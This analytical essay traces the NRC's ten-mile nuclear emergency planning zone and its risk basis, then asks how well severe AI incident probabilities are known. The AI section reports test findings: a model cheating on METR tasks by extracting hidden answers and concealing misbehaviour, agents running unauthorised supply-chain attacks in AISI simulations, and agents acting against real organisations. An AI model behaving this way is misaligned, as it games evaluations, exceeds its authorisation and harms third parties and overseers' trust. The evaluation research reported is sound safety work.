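Emergency planning was in the third category. According to the survey, the study's calculations had confirmed the judgement of Collins and colleagues' task force that planning for a generic distance was prudent and useful. Staff had also used the study to advise Sacramento County, California, on a suitable basis for its emergency plans, and had taken accident sequences from it to develop procedures for the NRC's response centre.

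Denton wanted staff to reconsider only three uses, which did not include the task force's. Two were a containment requirement for a proposed breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee and a safety target for reactors that fail to shut down. The third concerned the battery power that runs a plant's instruments and controls. In 1977 staff had told the NRC's safety advisers that a particular failure of this power would contribute only a fraction of one percent of the study's core-melt frequency, and that the public was therefore adequately protected while work on the problem continued. Staff had divided one absolute probability by another that different people had calculated in a different way. Although the result was a relative figure, the errors would cancel only if both probabilities were wrong by the same factor.

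The survey is weak evidence that the study had done little harm, because staff were reporting on themselves. Denton conceded that most of the NRC's letters about the study had not properly described its uncertainties, and that no one could tell from the record how much the study had influenced the staff's views. One employee, Demetrios Basdekas, had argued that reliance on the study contributed to faulty decisions and to misleading statements to Congress. The categories were also open to argument. The research office had put a director's court testimony about the study in the first category, but Denton's office moved it to the third because no licensing decision had depended on it.

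The January instructions also did not distinguish between using the study to "confirm" that a risk was acceptable and using it to "confirm" that plants needed more protection. Staff cited the study's pipe-failure probabilities in support of letting three reactors with failing steam-generator tubes run for another 60 days. In another case, they used the study to show that plants needed better ways of removing heat after shutdown, and noted that this use was conservative because it supported more safety. If the study's probabilities were too low, the first decision could expose people to more danger than staff realised, while the case for better heat removal would be even stronger.

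### Endorsing the ten-mile zone

The Three Mile Island accident began ten weeks after the policy statement. By late July, staff had prepared a package of papers recommending that the commissioners endorse the task force's zones. The index to that package, NRC (2024), lists five memos in support and one from a division that refused to concur. The division objected that nobody had analysed the costs and benefits, and that the draft policy did not reflect changes needed after public comment.

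The commissioners endorsed the guidance in October anyway. In the policy statement, the NRC called it "appropriate and prudent" for emergency planning to consider a range of accidents, including core melts. It recognised that the guidance might significantly affect many local governments but considered it necessary. It expected later guidance to cover how population, land use and weather could change a zone's size and shape.

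#### Whether the two decisions were consistent

The commissioners were arguably consistent. They distrusted the overall risk figure, which depends on how often accidents happen, but the ten-mile radius does not depend on that frequency. The January instructions also allowed staff to use the study in a supporting role, which is how the survey had described the task force's use of it. Distrust of a low risk estimate is also a reason to have an emergency plan, because the true risk may be higher.

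The opposing argument is that the zone depended on other parts of the study that were also in doubt. The commissioners allowed relative comparisons only where a lack of data did not invalidate them, but the task force's 30% figure for ten miles depended on how containments fail after a core melt, and almost nobody had data on that. The commissioners had also barred staff from using the consequence model to license individual sites until it was improved. Endorsing a generic distance complied with the wording of that instruction because it did not decide anything about a particular site, but within a year the NRC made that distance a condition of licensing at nearly every site.

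The first answer is right about the decision to require plans but less convincing about the ten-mile radius, because the task force's calculations could not rule out eight miles or fifteen. The commissioners acknowledged this in a 1987 decision about the Shoreham plant on Long Island. They wrote that the task force had not precisely calculated the safety margin in a ten-mile radius, and that the margin had been "qualitatively found adequate as a matter of judgment". If they had said so in 1979, they would have been less open to the charge of inconsistency.

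### From guidance to a licence condition

Before Three Mile Island, states and counties voluntarily wrote emergency plans for the area outside a plant, with advice from the NRC. A plant could get a licence even if the local plan was poor. In late 1979 the NRC proposed a rule, *Emergency Planning*, that would have made the agency's approval of state and local plans a condition of every new operating licence. Under the proposal, an existing plant might have to shut down or reduce power if its local plans were not approved within 180 days, or if the NRC withdrew approval and the authorities did not correct the faults within four months.

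In favor of such a requirement, staff noted that the General Accounting Office had already recommended one and that support was growing in Congress for imposing one by law. Against it, they noted that people in the United States evacuated some area about once a week, often without a plan. In 1971, 80,000 people in Los Angeles left within six hours when a dam seemed about to collapse, although no evacuation plan existed. That is good evidence that large numbers of people can leave quickly without rehearsal, but it is less relevant to a reactor accident that releases radioactive material within an hour or two, and radiation, unlike a failing dam, is invisible.

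Another objection was that approval might mean very little. At a hearing in May 1979, Representative Toby Moffett noted that three counties around Indian Point had no plans for a nuclear accident, although the NRC had approved New York's state plan. He asked whether the agency was creating an "illusion of protection". The agency's staff acknowledged that approval showed only that a plan addressed the essential elements on its list.

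The NRC also admitted that it had not had time for the careful review that a rule of this importance would normally receive. It called the changes interim and expected to revise them as it gained experience.

The final rule followed in August 1980. To license a plant, the NRC had to find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures could and would be taken in an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would assess the offsite plans and report to the NRC. For large reactors, the rule set the zones at about 10 and 50 miles, with boundaries adjusted to local conditions. Small reactors and gas-cooled ones could have zones of a different size, and Smith notes that the NRC has approved five-mile zones.

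Staff had warned that a state or county could stop a plant by refusing to plan, and this happened at Shoreham. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that people could not evacuate that part of Long Island safely, and both the county and New York State refused to take part in planning. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could consider a plan written by the plant's owner. It granted a full-power licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never operated commercially. Local officials could block the plan because it needed their police and roads, although they had no better estimate of the accident probability than the NRC did.

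### Requests to change the distance

Once the ten-mile radius was in the regulations, some people asked the NRC to enlarge it and others asked the NRC to shrink it. *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors* (Thompson, 1997) describes three petitions for larger zones or for zones calculated site by site. The commissioners denied all three, relying on the task force's view that officials could extend their response beyond ten miles if needed. In 2014, the NRC rejected NIRS's request for a 25-mile zone on similar grounds.

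In 1985 the owner of Calvert Cliffs in Maryland asked to shrink its emergency planning zone from ten miles to two, and in 1986 the applicants for Seabrook in New Hampshire asked for a one-mile zone. Both submitted calculations showing lower risks at their sites than the task force had considered. In 1988 NRC staff told the owner of Calvert Cliffs that they could not consider its request because they were still studying severe accidents. A licensing board found Seabrook's analysis too incomplete to consider further.

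The NRC's reply to Calvert Cliffs shows how much a dispute favors the existing rule. In 1979 the agency adopted a ten-mile zone although experts disagreed about severe accidents. In 1988 it declined to consider a two-mile zone because research on the same accidents was unfinished. This is defensible if the agency thinks that a zone that is too small does more harm than one that is too large. But owners could not satisfy the agency with a better estimate while that research continued.

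#### The 1997 staff paper

In 1993 the commissioners asked staff what criteria might justify simpler emergency planning for safer reactor designs. Thompson answered in a 1997 paper that applied the task force's tests to four improved water-cooled designs.

| Test | Result for the newer designs |
|---|---|
| How far could doses from design-basis accidents exceed the guides? | About 2 miles |
| Where does the chance of exceeding 1 rem after a lesser core melt fall substantially? | About 10 miles, as for existing reactors |
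| Where does the chance of exceeding 200 rem after a core melt fall substantially? | About 10 miles, as for existing reactors |
| How soon could a release begin after operators recognise a severe accident? | About 1½ hours, compared with half an hour |

Core melts were less likely in these designs, but not much less harmful if they happened. Because the zone depends on consequences, staff saw no reason to change it. They also thought an extra hour was too short to justify dropping the requirement for prompt public warnings.

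Staff would have reached a different conclusion if they had been willing to ignore very improbable accidents. They listed a probability cut-off as an unresolved matter, along with whether extra safety in a reactor's design could justify weaker emergency planning and whether federal, state and local response agencies would accept that. EPRI had already proposed that, for new plants, accidents giving more than 1 rem at the site boundary within 24 hours should have a combined frequency below one in a million per year. Staff thought a plant that met this standard might need little or no off-site planning, but they did not explain how to set the size of a zone.

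The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute suggested dividing the zone into an inner "response area" with prompt warnings and an outer "awareness area" where any effects would be small and slow. Britain later adopted a similar division into detailed and outline zones. Staff stopped work on the problem because nobody had formally petitioned for a change.

### Zones that depend on a calculated dose

By 2020 companies were designing reactors much smaller than those the task force had considered. NRC (2020) proposed alternative rules for small modular reactors and other new technologies that would base the size of the zone on the plant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the US Department of Energy told the NRC it "fully supports" the work because the method would give credit for the safety of newer designs.

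The NRC adopted the final rule, 10 CFR 50.160, in late 2023. An applicant who chooses to use it calculates the area in which members of the public could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours, taking account of how likely accidents are, what they release, how fast they develop and the weather. The emergency planning zone is the part of that area where people would also need prompt, pre-arranged protection. If the zone stays within the site boundary, the NRC does not require a dedicated radiological plan for the area outside.

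This is a reasonable use of the task force's method for a reactor that contains little radioactive material. But it lets accident probabilities affect the radius, which the task force had mostly avoided. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the site boundary is half a mile from a small reactor and doses fall with distance raised to the power 1.5. The plant has two severe accidents:

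- One gives 0.3 rem at the boundary, so it requires no zone outside.
- The other gives 20 rem at the boundary, but its calculated frequency is 1 in 5 million per year.

If the applicant leaves out accidents rarer than one in a million, the zone stops at the fence. If analysts underestimated the second accident's frequency by a factor of ten, it really happens once in 500,000 years and belongs in the calculation. Doses then exceed 1 rem out to

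0.5 × 20^(2/3) = 3.7 miles

and the zone outside the fence grows from nothing to about 43 square miles. A tenfold error in the frequency of every accident would not have moved the ten-mile boundary.

During the rulemaking, FEMA objected to letting a calculation remove the need for offsite emergency planning. In its view, such planning was a separate layer of protection in case the others failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists also objected that applicants would be relying on calculations for designs with little or no operating experience. Supporters of the rule can reply that a microreactor's small inventory of radioactive material limits what it can release, and that fire and police services already have general emergency plans. The first argument is strong when the small inventory limits the dose, but weak when the small planning zone depends on a low accident frequency. A general plan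 also may not specify what radiation readings would justify moving people.

### The position in late 2026

The NRC has moved further towards relying on calculated risk. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved Part 53, a set of voluntary rules for advanced reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that PRA played a mostly supporting role in the older licensing rules but is central to emergency planning under Part 53. The 1979 limits applied to one study's numbers, not to PRA in general, and methods have improved greatly since then. But the Lewis reviewers' condition of adequate data is harder to meet for a new design than it was for reactors that had already run for 200 reactor-years.

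A second proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. To qualify, an applicant must show that an accident would give people at the site boundary no more than 1 rem. According to The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the applicant can analyse either a "maximum hypothetical accident", chosen to be more severe than any likely event, or a "maximum credible accident", which excludes physically unrealistic assumptions. The NRC also proposed a limit of ten tonnes of nuclear fuel material, whatever dose the applicant calculates. The public comment period closed in June.

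The agency has also made exemptions easier to process. Since 29 April, it has been able to exempt plants from emergency planning requirements without preparing an environmental assessment each time, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. Closed plants with used fuel in their pools have regularly applied for these exemptions. Applicants must still pass the same safety test.

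On 1 July the NRC published a much broader proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, under a 2025 presidential order to overhaul its regulations. It combines 17 sets of changes, including more flexible emergency preparedness, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Another part would define which accidents a reactor's design must withstand, so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he hoped the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

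A further proposal followed in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists the proposal's main changes, none of which concerns emergency planning zones. The July proposal was not yet final in early October, so large existing reactors still had ten-mile zones, 47 years after the commissioners endorsed them.

### How Britain divides the work

Great Britain has no equivalent of the ten-mile radius. Under its 2019 radiation emergency regulations, a site's operator identifies what could go wrong and assesses the consequences for people outside the site. It then sends the local authority a report recommending a minimum distance for urgent protective action.

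The local authority sets the boundary of the detailed emergency planning zone. Before 2019 the national regulator set it. The local authority may choose a larger area than the operator recommends, for example to avoid splitting a village or to include a care home just outside the recommended area, but it may not choose a smaller one. The operator must review its assessment at least every three years, and sooner if its work changes significantly.

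Each part of the decision goes to people who know something about it. The operator understands the plant, and the council knows which roads flood and where elderly people live. The main weakness is that few councils employ anyone who can challenge a calculation of how much radioactive material would escape. The operator may prefer a small zone, and a council without that expertise can add to the recommended distance but can't tell whether it was right. The arrangement therefore relies on inspection by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator.

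An operator's assessment can also enlarge a zone. At Burghfield in Berkshire, where the Atomic Weapons Establishment assembles and maintains nuclear warheads, the first assessment under the new regulations led the council to roughly double the zone's radius, from about 1.5 kilometres to just over 3. A housing developer with land inside the new boundary challenged it in the High Court and lost in 2021. The developer could dispute how this zone had been set, whereas under a fixed national distance it could have disputed only the rule. Each new assessment may give someone else a reason to bring a similar challenge.

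### The choices a regulator has to make

#### Who has to prove the case

When nobody can show whether an estimate is too high or too low, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. The NRC kept the ten-mile distance without having to prove it was right, because neither the plant owners who argued that two miles was enough nor the critics who argued that ten was too few could prove their case.

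The regulator should therefore decide who has to prove what before the parties argue about the risk estimate. It makes more sense for the owner to prove that a plant needs less planning than the standard, because the owner has the design data and gains from the reduction. Residents cannot run a probabilistic risk assessment, so it would be unreasonable to require one before they can ask for more protection. They could instead be required to identify a specific weakness, such as an accident the analysts left out or a road the plan assumes will stay open.

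#### Whether a lower estimate may shrink a plan

Regulators can be misled if they treat higher and lower new estimates alike, because owners decide which studies to submit. Suppose 20 similar plants would each expose people at the fence to 2 rem in a severe accident, and each owner commissions an estimate with an error factor of 5. About 24% of the estimates will be below 1 rem by chance. If the limit is 1 rem, about five owners will apply for a zone that ends at the fence, and none of them should get it. The other 15 will not apply, so the regulator will see only the estimates that are wrongly below the limit.

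A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring every plant to submit an estimate, or by commissioning an independent one before approving a reduction. The opposite bias also exists, because campaigners will present the studies with the highest estimates and officials who fear blame may accept them too easily. A larger zone can also cause harm, as the deaths among evacuated hospital patients at Fukushima showed.

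#### What margin covers the uncertainty nobody has calculated

A common way to add a margin is to compare a high percentile of the calculated dose with the limit. If the median dose at the fence is 0.3 rem and the error factor is 5, the mean is about 0.5 rem and the 95th percentile is 1.5 rem. The plant would meet a 1-rem limit on its mean but exceed it on its 95th percentile. However, the percentile does not account for accidents missing from the model.

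Margins that do not come from the calculation can cover mistakes in it. One is the ten-tonne limit in the microreactor proposal, which restricts how much material could escape even in an accident that nobody has foreseen. Another is a minimum level of planning outside the fence, which is essentially what FEMA wanted to keep. Such margins are somewhat arbitrary, and Nieh has said that he wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism". A regulator who removes a margin should at least say which mistakes it covered and what will cover them afterwards.

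Very small probabilities can make any margin look unnecessary. In a 2023 presentation defending emergency planning, Smith used the Reactor Safety Study to illustrate how unlikely the accidents behind such planning are, "down to 1 chance in 10 lifetimes of the universe", or about one in 140 billion years. In 1979, the commissioners had told staff to attach a warning when they compared such figures with other risks. Smith's slide does not include the warning, though Smith may have added it aloud.

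#### When to reopen the decision

The NRC strengthened its planning rules after an accident, and in 1997 it put off considering reductions until the industry petitioned for them. Regulators who wait for an accident act late, and if they wait for petitions, only those who can afford to prepare one decide what gets considered. Britain requires a review every three years, which avoids both problems, but operators and councils have to repeat the work even when little has changed.

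A regulator can also say in advance what evidence would justify a review. For a zone based on consequences, this would be evidence that dangerous doses reach further than expected, that releases start sooner or later than expected, or that people cannot leave as the plan assumes. A new estimate of how often cores melt would justify reviewing only zones that depend on a probability cut-off, and the regulator would have to check all of those zones whenever an accident or a new study changed the estimate.

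In the United States, it is also harder to add a requirement than to keep one. With some exceptions, the NRC can impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if it would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. A regulator that approves a small zone based on an uncertain estimate may therefore find it difficult to enlarge the zone later. It can avoid this by writing the conditions for enlargement into the original licence, while the owner still needs its approval. The NRC's September proposal would change how it decides whether to impose new requirements on existing plants.

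## How well the probability of a severe AI incident is known

The Reactor Safety Study gave planners a single frequency for core melts. Researchers studying severe AI incidents have so far produced only partial figures. They have asked experts how likely an epidemic is, modelled cyberattacks step by step, run a trial in a biology laboratory, and tested what AI models can do and how often they break the rules. Most of these figures describe something that happens well before any harm to the public, so a planner needs further estimates to turn them into a probability of a severe incident.

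The work is mainly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and agents, which are LLMs connected to software tools that let them carry out long tasks on their own. The surveys and risk models cover harm that people cause, with or without AI, but not loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible.

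### Surveys of experts and forecasters

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute summarises the answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

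Most respondents did not expect an AI system to do that until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in 2025. If the experts meant their conditional answers literally, their estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%.

A later FRI survey suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median across all 77 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should if anything have raised the estimate. The panel was different, so the survey doesn't show that particular experts contradicted themselves. But people seem to find it hard to predict how a test result would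 change their minds.

The 77 also disagreed very widely, which the median does not show. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Officials would need the mean for a break-even test, and here it was at least 0.33%. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean was at least 1.3%.

These surveys give a yearly probability of public harm but don't show how it was reached. A reviewer can't trace the 0.3% back to an assumed number of attackers or an assumed chance that an attack succeeds, and so can't look for the kind of error that reviewers found in the Reactor Safety Study.

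### Models built from steps

A risk model shows the steps behind its estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI systems, but warns that these systems are difficult to assess because they adapt to new contexts and are hard to interpret. Traditional PRA also focuses on technical failures, while AI may cause harm through its wider effects on society.

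Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a similar approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state groups. The largest group of authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. For each kind of attack they estimated:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

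They first estimated these four factors for attackers who used little or no AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks from two standard tests of hacking skill. They used Monte Carlo sampling to combine the results.

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. For the other eight models, LLMs played the part of the experts. Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups on the ransomware model, where the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the LLMs did, in places more than ten times larger.

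The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two. Part of the decrease came from the estimating method, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean. This made AI appear to hinder attackers.

Errors can also compound across the four factors. If each factor has an error factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the product has an error factor of 9. But an expert who misjudges what AI can do will probably misjudge all four factors in the same direction, which could raise the error factor to as much as 81.

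Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their data are incomplete, because criminals publish little about failed attacks and victims often keep successful ones quiet. Their models describe attackers in detail but not how defenders would respond, and they cannot represent kinds of attack nobody has thought of. The most serious gap for an emergency planner is that the models do not treat rare, catastrophic attacks separately. They produce an average yearly loss, which could come from thousands of small thefts or from one attack that shuts down hospitals. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

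*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the probability of a disaster from historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering students able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps significantly with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Reviewers' median forecasts were similar, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

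### The biology trial

The increase of ten percentage points is an assumption. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a measurement of it, a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs, which ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

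Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from LLMs reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to LLMs multiplying it by about 2.6.

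The main result should not be read as evidence that LLMs do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if LLMs doubled the odds of success.

The figure of 1.42 is also a ratio, so turning it into a probability requires knowing the baseline risk it multiplies. That baseline depends on how many people would attempt such a thing, how many could obtain the materials (which the trial supplied) and combine the separate steps into a working whole, and whether the result would spread. If the chance that a novice causes an epidemic were 1 in 10,000 a year without AI, and rose in proportion to success in the laboratory, the trial's interval would give 0.74 to 2.62 in 10,000, a 3.5-fold range. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' panel disagreed about the overall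 risk by a factor of 200, so the trial measured one of the better-known parts of the calculation.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and more practised users might do better. However, participants who used the LLMs more did not succeed more often at growing cells, the only task for which the team tested this.

### How METR's scoring changed the answer

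A capability test measures what a model can do without a human user. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

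| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the top row contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers only the uncertainty under one scoring rule, and the choice of rule affects the estimate more. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure, but finding a hole in the test environment is a skill that matters for safety, which is a reason to count it as a success. There is also little data on long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

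METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond other models at the time, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

Even an exact time horizon would be far from enough to estimate the probability of harm, because it only bounds what a model could do. For a severe incident to occur, someone would also have to direct the model at a harmful goal, or the model would have to pursue one unprompted. Safeguards would then have to fail, and the attempt would have to do serious damage.

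METR also found that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR took some comfort in how easy this was to spot, but said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded misbehaviour is therefore harder to interpret than a fall in recorded pump failures, because pumps cannot learn to hide their failures.

### Attacks in simulation

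On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published tests of how often models attack when their instructions do not permit it. The agents did security work inside a simulation, and researchers counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack by putting harmful code into open-source software outside the scope of their task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

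AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI said the main limitation of the results was that a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than in real use.

The 29.2% is a conditional probability, the chance of an attack given this kind of task and no filters. To get a yearly risk, a planner would need something like:

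severe attacks per year = similar tasks per year × 0.292 × chance that safeguards fail × chance that an attack does severe harm

Suppose there are 100 such tasks a year, safeguards miss one attack in 100, and one in 100 of those missed attacks does severe harm. With Astra's 29.2%, that gives about 0.003 severe incidents a year. If all three invented inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the true figure could be about 3 a year or 3 in a million years. Using Sol's 6.3% instead of Astra's 29.2% changes the result by less than a factor of five.

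Even the ranking of the two models may not carry over to other settings. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did better than Sol, with figures for going beyond an authorised target of 0% and 48% respectively, as quoted by the security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tasks were different. A planner who had seen only one set would have misjudged which model was safer in the other setting.

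### Counting incidents

A record of real incidents needs fewer assumptions, but someone has to decide what counts as one incident. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access, and some acted against real people and organisations. In a technical paper quoted on Willison's blog, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, with no known harm.

The 16% obtained by dividing 19 by 122 is not an incident rate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, and that researchers traced them all to "a few connected behaviors". The actions may also have shared a cause, since OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. As with the three reactors at Fukushima, these related events are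 weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. The runs were also hacking tests, so they are a poor sample of how people ordinarily use agents.

### Why past frequencies are a weak guide

Reactors change slowly, so a year of reactor operation in the 1980s is still useful evidence. Past use of AI models is weaker evidence because the models change within months. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete alone doubles every few months.

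A record with no incidents can rule out little when the danger is growing quickly. Suppose that some kind of severe AI incident has not happened in three years. If its rate is constant, then by the 3/N rule the rate is probably no more than one a year. If the rate instead doubles every four months, the expected number of incidents in the coming year is seven times the expected number over all three past years, and the same record is consistent with as many as 21 incidents in the coming year. This is not a forecast, because incidents may not grow as fast as capability and safeguards may reduce them.

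Human attackers make the probability harder to estimate because they respond to what defenders do. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. If defenders use a risk model to block the most likely route, attackers can switch to one with a low estimated probability. That estimate then becomes wrong because people acted on the model, unlike an estimate of how often a pump or valve fails.

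Safeguards can also lose their effect suddenly. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in December that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading ones by four to six months. An attacker can run such a model without the developer's filters. A risk model that assumes safeguards stop 99 attacks in 100 could therefore be out of date within half a year. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That would include SaferAI's cyber models, which were only a year old.

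### How forecasts have compared with results

Forecasters have underestimated AI in some cases and overestimated it in others. They expected it to match top virologists on a written test years later than it did, but they overestimated how much LLMs would help in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 27% of the trial's LLM group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The virologists predicted 40% and the superforecasters 16%.

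AISI underestimated AI models' hacking ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, although a configuration mistake had given both models more access than AISI intended.

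Twelve successes in 12 attempts mean that the success rate on the Zero Energy network is probably at least 78%. Zero Energy had no security team watching it, so the result is much weaker evidence about networks that do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

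In these three cases, people underestimated how soon models would pass tests and overestimated how much a model would help a beginner with physical work. Three cases are too few to justify adjusting the next forecast, but they are a reason to distrust any estimate of public danger inferred directly from a test score.

### Who checks the estimates

Outsiders can review much of this work, but few of them are fully independent. OpenAI had a contractual right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

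The field is also small, so when several estimates agree, a planner should ask how many separate groups produced them. For example, Luca Righetti is an author of both the biology trial and the 2025 expert survey. He is also listed as an adviser or reviewer in the acknowledgements of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to SaferAI's cyber report.

### Whether the numbers help

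Some comparisons hold even if the absolute figures are badly wrong. Experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They put it at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. If both estimates are ten times too high, the two measures together would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. The comparison fails, however, if the experts misjudged how much the measures would help. The use of conditional probabilities for the ten-mile zone had the same strength and weakness.

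People can also use numbers to check whether their beliefs are consistent. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a new trial in which LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median risk of an outbreak roughly doubled. If risk rises in proportion to novices' success, novices account for between a quarter and a third of the panel's 0.3%, or a little under 0.1% a year. The bioterrorism model's starting figure for lone attackers was 0.1% to 0.15%. A hundredfold gap would have shown that someone had made a mistake, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because the two definitions differ and the experts may have relied on the same few historical cases.

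Murray and colleagues argue for publishing numbers mainly because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may not notice that one expects ten times as many attackers while the other expects ten times as much damage per attack. With numbers, they know what to investigate. The forecasts of Parry and colleagues' panel moved closer together after its members saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though people can also converge on a shared error.

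The objection to giving figures is that people repeat them without their conditions. Readers can easily mistake a 42% increase in success on a laboratory task for a 42% increase in the risk of bioterrorism, or 29.2% for the chance that a model will attack someone. Readers of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary made the same kind of mistake, even though the study had far better data. A precise figure can also make an arbitrary cut-off look scientific. If a government planned only for events with an estimated probability above 0.1% a year, the median estimate in Parry and colleagues' survey would justify including a human-caused epidemic, but at least a quarter of the respondents gave estimates too low to qualify.

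The objection is strongest when officials want to use a low estimate as a reason to ignore an incident, and weaker when they are deciding whether to pay for a particular preparation. At least three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' panel gave an estimate high enough to justify a preparation that breaks even at an annual probability of 1 in 50,000. If the preparation breaks even at 1 in 1,000 a year, the panel's disagreement affects the decision, and another survey is unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

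## Preparing for AI incidents without an agreed probability

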